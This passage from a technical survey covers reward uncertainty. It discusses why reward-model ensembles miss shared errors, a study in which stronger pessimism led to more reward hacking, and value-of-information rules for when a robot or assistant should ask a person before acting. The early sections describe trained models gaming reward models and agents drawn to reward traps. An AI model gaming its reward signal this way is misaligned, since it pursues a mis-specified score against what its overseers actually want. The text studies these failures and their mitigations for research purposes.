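Suppose every reward model in an ensemble overrates long responses by 2 points, so the hypotheses share an error, as in the colour example. For those responses, the average, lowest and entropic scores all rise by 2, and the variance doesn't change. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can't reveal such an error. For any shared error h, the scores would be exactly the same if the models were right and the response were h points better.

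Adding models does not remove the problem. If J models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²·[1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J]

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5σ². In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models reduced the variance only about as much as 1.5 independent models would.

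They also compared ways of combining the scores of five models to choose among 32 answers that a small language model wrote to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The lowest score and the variance penalty each picked a correct answer for 13 problems, the average for 12, and the best single model for 9. The differences between the ensemble rules are well within the margin of error. Averaged over all the models, using five instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points and reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. The test covers a single task and a generator that solved only 3% of the problems, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from caution elsewhere.

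Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as checkable answers. Another reward model may not be good enough. When Afrin and Shihab held back two models from different families as checks, the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### When a cautious start makes things worse

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more caution led to more reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a public set of preferences between responses, with three strengths of the penalty for moving away from a reference model. They then trained it further on the average score of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on mathematics problems. They measured damage as how far the reward score rose above accuracy, each divided by its starting value, summed over the run. The damage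 was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

This is weak evidence, because three settings would come out in this order by chance one time in six. In the run with the weakest penalty, the measured gap was about −3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting accuracy close to zero. The strength of the penalty also varied in the second stage, so the result can't be attributed to the first stage alone. Sahoo and colleagues expected the most conservative model to write responses unlike those the reward models had trained on, but they found the opposite. The experiment also tested only one kind of caution, staying close to the reference model. The trainer did not lower the reward for responses on which the reward models disagreed, so the result provides little evidence about rules that do.

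### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested such a discount on agents in grid worlds and simulated walking robots. With the settings in the paper, the agent ranks actions by

μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

where μ is the average of five estimates of the action's value, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the rewards that three simulated human annotators give.

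In a 10-by-10 grid, the goal was worth 10 points and each step cost 0.1. Three traps appeared to be worth 4 points each but were bad under the true objective. Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary learning agent (DQN) visited traps 4,289.5 times on average, while the discounting agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Three methods that limit changes to the policy or lower the value of unfamiliar actions did no better than DQN.

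A test on a smaller grid measured the effect of each part of the method. An ordinary agent visited the trap 16.2 times. An agent that calculated both kinds of uncertainty but ignored them when choosing actions visited it 13.5 times. Discounting by the disagreement between value estimates reduced the visits to 4, discounting by the annotators' disagreement reduced them to 9, and using both reduced them to about 0.

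However, Singha created the annotators' disagreement by making one of the three five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere. The method assumes that rewards are more wrong where uncertainty is higher, and this design made the assumption true. If all three annotators had rated the traps equally highly, they would not have disagreed there, and the agent would have had no warning.

It's also unclear how useful the discounting agent was. In the large grid its average reward was 1.23, while walking straight to the goal would earn about 8, so it must often have failed to get there. In the small grid its true return was −4.0, which is better than the ordinary agent's −19.8 but the same as an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Its observed return of 9.1 would fit an agent that reached the goal, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

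The formula also fails when values are negative. With a total uncertainty of 2, an action worth −6 on average scores −2, which beats an action certain to return −3. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers an action's score only when its average value is positive.

### When the lowest reward cannot choose

Caution can fail even when the true objective is among the candidates. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a model that writes several responses to a prompt and must pick a good one. Each response has reward 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and at least one is very likely to be good. The model has seen examples of good and bad responses to other prompts. A cautious method scores each response by its lowest reward across all reward functions that fit the examples and allow at least one good response to the new prompt, then picks a response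 that scores 1.

This works in one of their examples. Suppose the possible responses are numbered. For each prompt, all responses up to some unknown limit are good and all later ones are bad, and the limit for one prompt gives no information about the limit for another. If the model writes responses 4 and 5, at least one is good, so response 4 must be good, but response 5 may be bad. Their lowest possible rewards are 1 and 0, so the model picks response 4. A model that had settled on a single good-or-bad reward function before it saw the responses could do no better than chance at telling 4 from 5, because it would have had to guess the limit.

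The counterexample has two responses, Y0 and Y1, and an unlimited number of prompts. Y0 is good for every prompt except possibly one unknown prompt, for which Y1 is certain to be good. For all other prompts, Y1 may be good or bad. If the examples have not revealed the exception, a new prompt might be it. Some reward functions that fit the examples then rate Y0 good and Y1 bad, and others do the reverse. The lowest reward is 0 for both responses, so the cautious rule can't choose between them. The regret rule can't either, because the largest regret is 1 for both.

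Choosing Y0 is still a good policy because it can be wrong on only one prompt. If that prompt is common, it will probably appear among the examples, and if it is rare, mistakes on it hardly matter. The cautious rule can't take this into account, because it gives the possibility that the current prompt is the exception as much weight as all the other possibilities combined. A robot that used the expected-value rule and considered each of a thousand prompts equally likely to be the exception would choose Y0.

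Hanneke and colleagues propose a method that succeeds in both examples without using probabilities for the reward functions. The model learns from the examples to predict which of two responses is better when only one is good. It then compares every pair of responses to the new prompt and picks the one with the most wins. If the predictions are right, each good response beats all the bad ones, while a bad response can beat only other bad ones, so the response with the most wins is always good. They prove that this works for every class of reward functions learnable in their sense, if the class contains the true reward function.

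## Whether to be cautious or to ask

If the person who wants the parcel is available, the robot could ask them about the ground before choosing a route. If such questions can settle the objective, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected, caution is only a stopgap. Brown and colleagues' planner takes the posterior as given, so it stays as cautious as its settings make it. Which approach makes sense depends on how useful an answer would be and how hard it is to get.

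### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected return if the robot acts after hearing the answer, minus the expected return if it acts now. For a question q with possible answers y, it is

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y)·max_a E[v(a, R) | y] − max_a E[v(a, R)]

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model ask a question only if the value of the information gained exceeds the cost c of asking.

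In the parcel example, the robot's best option now is to cut the corner (B), which earns 5.5 on average. If it knew the objective, it would earn 7.6 on average, so an answer that reveals the objective is worth up to 2.1. Of this gain, 1.1 comes from crossing the patch under H1 and 1.0 from staying put under H3. H2 adds nothing because the robot would cut the corner anyway.

A question that reveals only part of the objective is worth less. "Does the ground matter at all?" is worth 1.65, and "Must I keep off it altogether?" is worth 1.4. The second is worth nearly as much, although its answer carries less than half the information (0.47 bits against 0.99, where an evenly balanced yes-or-no question yields one bit), because it asks about the hypothesis under which mistakes do the most harm. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) similarly predicts that in human conversation, uncertainty should prompt clarifying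 questions mainly when mistakes have serious consequences.

### How much each rule would pay

The other decision rules can treat "ask, then take the best route" as a fifth action, with returns of 10 − c, 6 − c and −c under H1, H2 and H3. If the person always tells the truth, the table shows the highest c at which each rule would still choose to ask.

| Rule | Score without asking | Score after a free answer | Most it would pay | Can adding a constant under one hypothesis change this? |
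|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 10 | 10 | 0 | no |
| Expected value | 5.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | no |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Percentile, δ = 0.10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | yes |
| Tail average, worst 20% | 2 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Regret (largest) | 5 | 0 | 5 | no |

The most-likely rule never gives up any return to ask a question because it already treats H1 as certain. The worst-case rule doesn't either, because the answer might be H3, under which no action returns more than 0. Staying put already guarantees 0, so even a question that lowers the return by 0.01 makes the worst case worse. The percentile rule's value of 6 is the corner's return under H2. The answer would improve the returns under H1 and H3, but neither limits that value.

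The tail average gives equal weight to H2 and H3 here. An answer raises the return by 1 over the detour (C) under each of them, so a robot using this rule asks if c is at most 1. The limit on c is highest under the regret rule, at 5, because the detour could be 5 points worse than the best route, while a robot that asks loses only c under every hypothesis. If the robot may choose between routes at random, its largest regret without asking is 4, so the limit falls to 4.

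Three of these results depend on the reference point. If the engineer measures returns relative to the detour, the worst-case robot will give up as much as 1 point of return to ask, because the informed robot then gets 5, 1 and 1 under the three hypotheses, while the detour gets 0 under each. Subtracting 5 from every return under H1 makes the robot using the percentile rule give up as much as 1 point too. Adding 20 to every return under H3 means the robot using the tail-average rule will give up nothing to ask, because H2 then fills the whole tail and the corner is already the best route under H2.

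So a cautious rule doesn't necessarily make a robot ask, even when the answer would end its caution. When asking costs 1.5, the expected-value robot asks, while the tail-average robot takes the detour without asking. The relation between caution and asking can also be irregular. Under the entropic rule from the previous section, the highest cost at which the robot would ask is 2.1 when β is very large, about 2.8 at β = 10 and about 1.0 at β = 1, and it falls to zero as β does. Similarly, *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) proves that making expected-utility maximisers more risk-averse does not reliably make information more valuable to them.

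*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) studies decision makers who plan for the worst of a set of probability distributions. The tail-average rule is an example because it takes the lowest expected return over a set of altered posteriors. For such decision makers, each further unit of information adds no more value than the one before.

One answer can also be useful on many trips. If the robot has to make ten deliveries across the same ground and would otherwise take the same route every time, the answer is worth 21 under the expected-value rule, 10 under the tail average and 50 under the regret rule. It is still worth nothing under the worst-case and percentile rules. Anyone who wants a robot that follows the worst-case rule to be cautious only temporarily therefore has to decide separately when it should ask.

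### Three systems that ask

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends inverse reward design by having the program ask questions. In its example, Alice wants a program to buy cheap flights. She would pay $5 more to avoid a stopover and $3 more to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets to mention overnight flights because the program never picks a bad one in training. Her finished reward function shows only which flight she likes best. The program therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one of which would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the one she wants, but her choice reveals that she minds flying overnight.

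The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

H[answer] − E[H[answer | true reward]]

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. The first term favours questions whose answers the program can't predict. The second penalises questions whose answers would be unpredictable even given what Alice wants, because she would more or less be guessing. The program can also fix most of the weights and let her adjust the others with sliders.

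Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with hot and cold objects. Most of the experiments used a million candidate reward functions. Small questions began to outperform ordinary inverse reward design in new environments after as few as five answers. Questions chosen by information gain did better than random ones, and their advantage grew as uncertainty fell. But the answers came from simulated people who followed the same model of human choice that the program assumed.

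The program also planned with the posterior mean, so it took no precautions while it was still learning. It could not ask about lava, which is missing from the training map.

Liampas designed his system for a robot that is already at work. The robot collects a batch of the environments it encounters and asks one question about all of them: which of several reward functions works best in each? It updates its posterior and moves on to the next batch. It needs the cautious planner because it acts in those environments before asking about them.

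With five environments and five questions per batch, the robot needed 30 answers from the simulated person to identify the true reward function. With ten environments, ten answers to a single question were enough. When he ran the earlier method himself, using a single environment, the robot was nearly optimal after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. Part of the gap may be due to how he chose questions for both methods, since he lacked the computing resources to use better ways of choosing them.

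In another experiment, each batch introduced features that were new to the robot, and it needed about 40 answers. While the posterior was still wide, the cautious planner's returns varied about half as much as those of a planner that maximised expected reward. The person has to answer separately for each environment, which is a lot of work, but when Liampas asked for one answer per batch instead, the posterior never settled on a single reward function. His robot also asked a fixed number of questions, regardless of how useful the answers would be.

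In the third system, by Shah and colleagues, a robot inferred formulas for setting a table from two demonstrations, then asked about them by performing a run that the teacher judged acceptable or not. It chose the run whose probability of being acceptable was closest to one half. In the example with the plate and the bowl, the robot puts down the bowl without the plate, which is acceptable with probability 0.7. The order doesn't matter if the teacher accepts this, but otherwise the plate has to come first.

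The robot that chose its own runs ended up closer to the true formula than one that acted at random or one that received the same number of extra demonstrations. This comparison used 200 simulations for each number of questions from one to six, with a new true formula each time. The robot with extra demonstrations was as confident as the one that chose its own runs but more often wrong, perhaps because repeated demonstrations led it to infer requirements that didn't exist.

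In one study, 27 people each taught a real robot to set a table by giving two demonstrations and judging three of its runs. The robot then set the table correctly in all three test runs for each person. The most likely formula was exactly right for 16 of the 27 people, and the median similarity between the posterior and the true formula was 0.83. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the questions helped. The method also assumes that teachers never misjudge a run.

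A robot that asks in this way deliberately does something that may well be wrong. This is fine with tableware, which the teacher can pick up again. But if H3 is true, a parcel robot that crossed the patch to find out whether the person minded would already have done the damage.

### Acting first and being corrected

A user who sees a mistake may correct it without being asked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these corrections when calculating whether to ask. Its assistant, REVOIR, keeps a short, weighted list of the user's possible intentions, uses a language model to simulate the user's replies, and compares the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. When users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions than the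 other methods tested and needed fewer clarifications overall, counting the corrections.

Suppose the person in the parcel example watches every trip and always explains afterwards what they wanted. Under the expected-value rule, asking before the first trip is then worth 2.1 however many trips follow, because their correction would settle the later trips anyway. Without corrections, asking would be worth 21 over ten trips. But a correction can't undo the first trip, so it is a poor substitute for asking when a mistake on that trip would be irreversible.

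REVOIR also did well on household tasks in which simulated users had hidden preferences. With examples from other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, with about one-eleventh as many questions. In both this study and the one by Dong and colleagues, the alternative to asking was to take the action that was best on average, so neither compares asking with a risk-averse rule.

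### The cost of a question

Dong and colleagues varied the number of points deducted per question in a guessing game with 100 animals and 15 diseases, where a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. With 0.05 points deducted per question, their method earned 5.01 points and the best tuned alternative earned 3.65. At 0.10, their method earned 1.38 points and the best alternative earned 2.28. At 0.20, their method lost 0.96 points, while a model that asked nothing broke even. An agent that values its questions correctly should not do worse on average than one that never asks, so the language model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed deduction per question simplifies the effort that answering takes.

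Whether an agent should ask also depends on who else needs the person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent can also search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. They show that scoring each agent's question separately can't always produce the best order, because each question delays the others in the queue. An agent with other work may do better to ask early and work while it waits. Their policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Over 864 simulated cases, its costs averaged 0.07% above the optimum and 18% to 31% below those of three standard rules. In their model, however, every answer is correct and no task can be finished without the missing information, so an agent never has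 to choose between asking and guessing.

### Unreliable answers

Regan and Boutilier point out that people find it extremely hard to put precise numbers on how strongly they prefer one thing to another. This is one reason their robot asks only whether a reward is at least some amount. A person can also answer by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble, but a dislike of gambling may then affect the answer.

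Suppose the person names the true hypothesis 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. The value of the question under the expected-value rule then falls from 2.1 to about 1.5. If the person says that the robot must not touch the ground, the probability of H3 rises only to two thirds. The detour then returns 1 on average and staying put returns 0, so the expected-value robot takes the detour and touches the edge of the patch despite the answer. A robot that maximizes the average over the worst 20% of outcomes stays put. Caution is still useful here after the question because the answer leaves some doubt.

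The worst-case rule has the opposite problem. Because the person's answer might be mistaken, it never completely rules out H3. The robot therefore stays put even if the person says the ground doesn't matter, unless it can drop unlikely hypotheses.

### When the robot can stop asking

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that an agent need not stay cautious forever, even when its mistakes are irreversible. They consider a case where one action leads to high rewards forever, the other leads to low rewards forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. No agent can solve this problem alone, because it cannot try both actions. They therefore give the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what the mentor would do in the current state. The agent asks in unfamiliar states and applies what it has learned to similar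 ones.

Under these assumptions, the average shortfall from the mentor's reward approaches zero over time, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. The guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor, so the agent may repeat the mentor's mistakes. It also depends on a reliable measure of similarity. If the measure treats wet cement as similar to dry concrete, the robot won't ask when it should.

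Progress can also be very slow. Over T steps, the bound on the total shortfall grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall after a million steps is about 3% of its starting value when n is 1, but about 53% when n is 10.

The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues consider settings such as a self-driving car with a backup driver, where somebody is already watching. In the parcel example, the person may be in a meeting. Suppose they can't answer for an hour, the parcel contains medicine, and an hour's delay loses 3 points under every hypothesis. Waiting then loses more than the 2.1 points that the answer is worth under the expected-value rule, so the robot has to set off without it. It goes across the corner under the expected-value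 rule and takes the detour under the tail average over the worst 20%.
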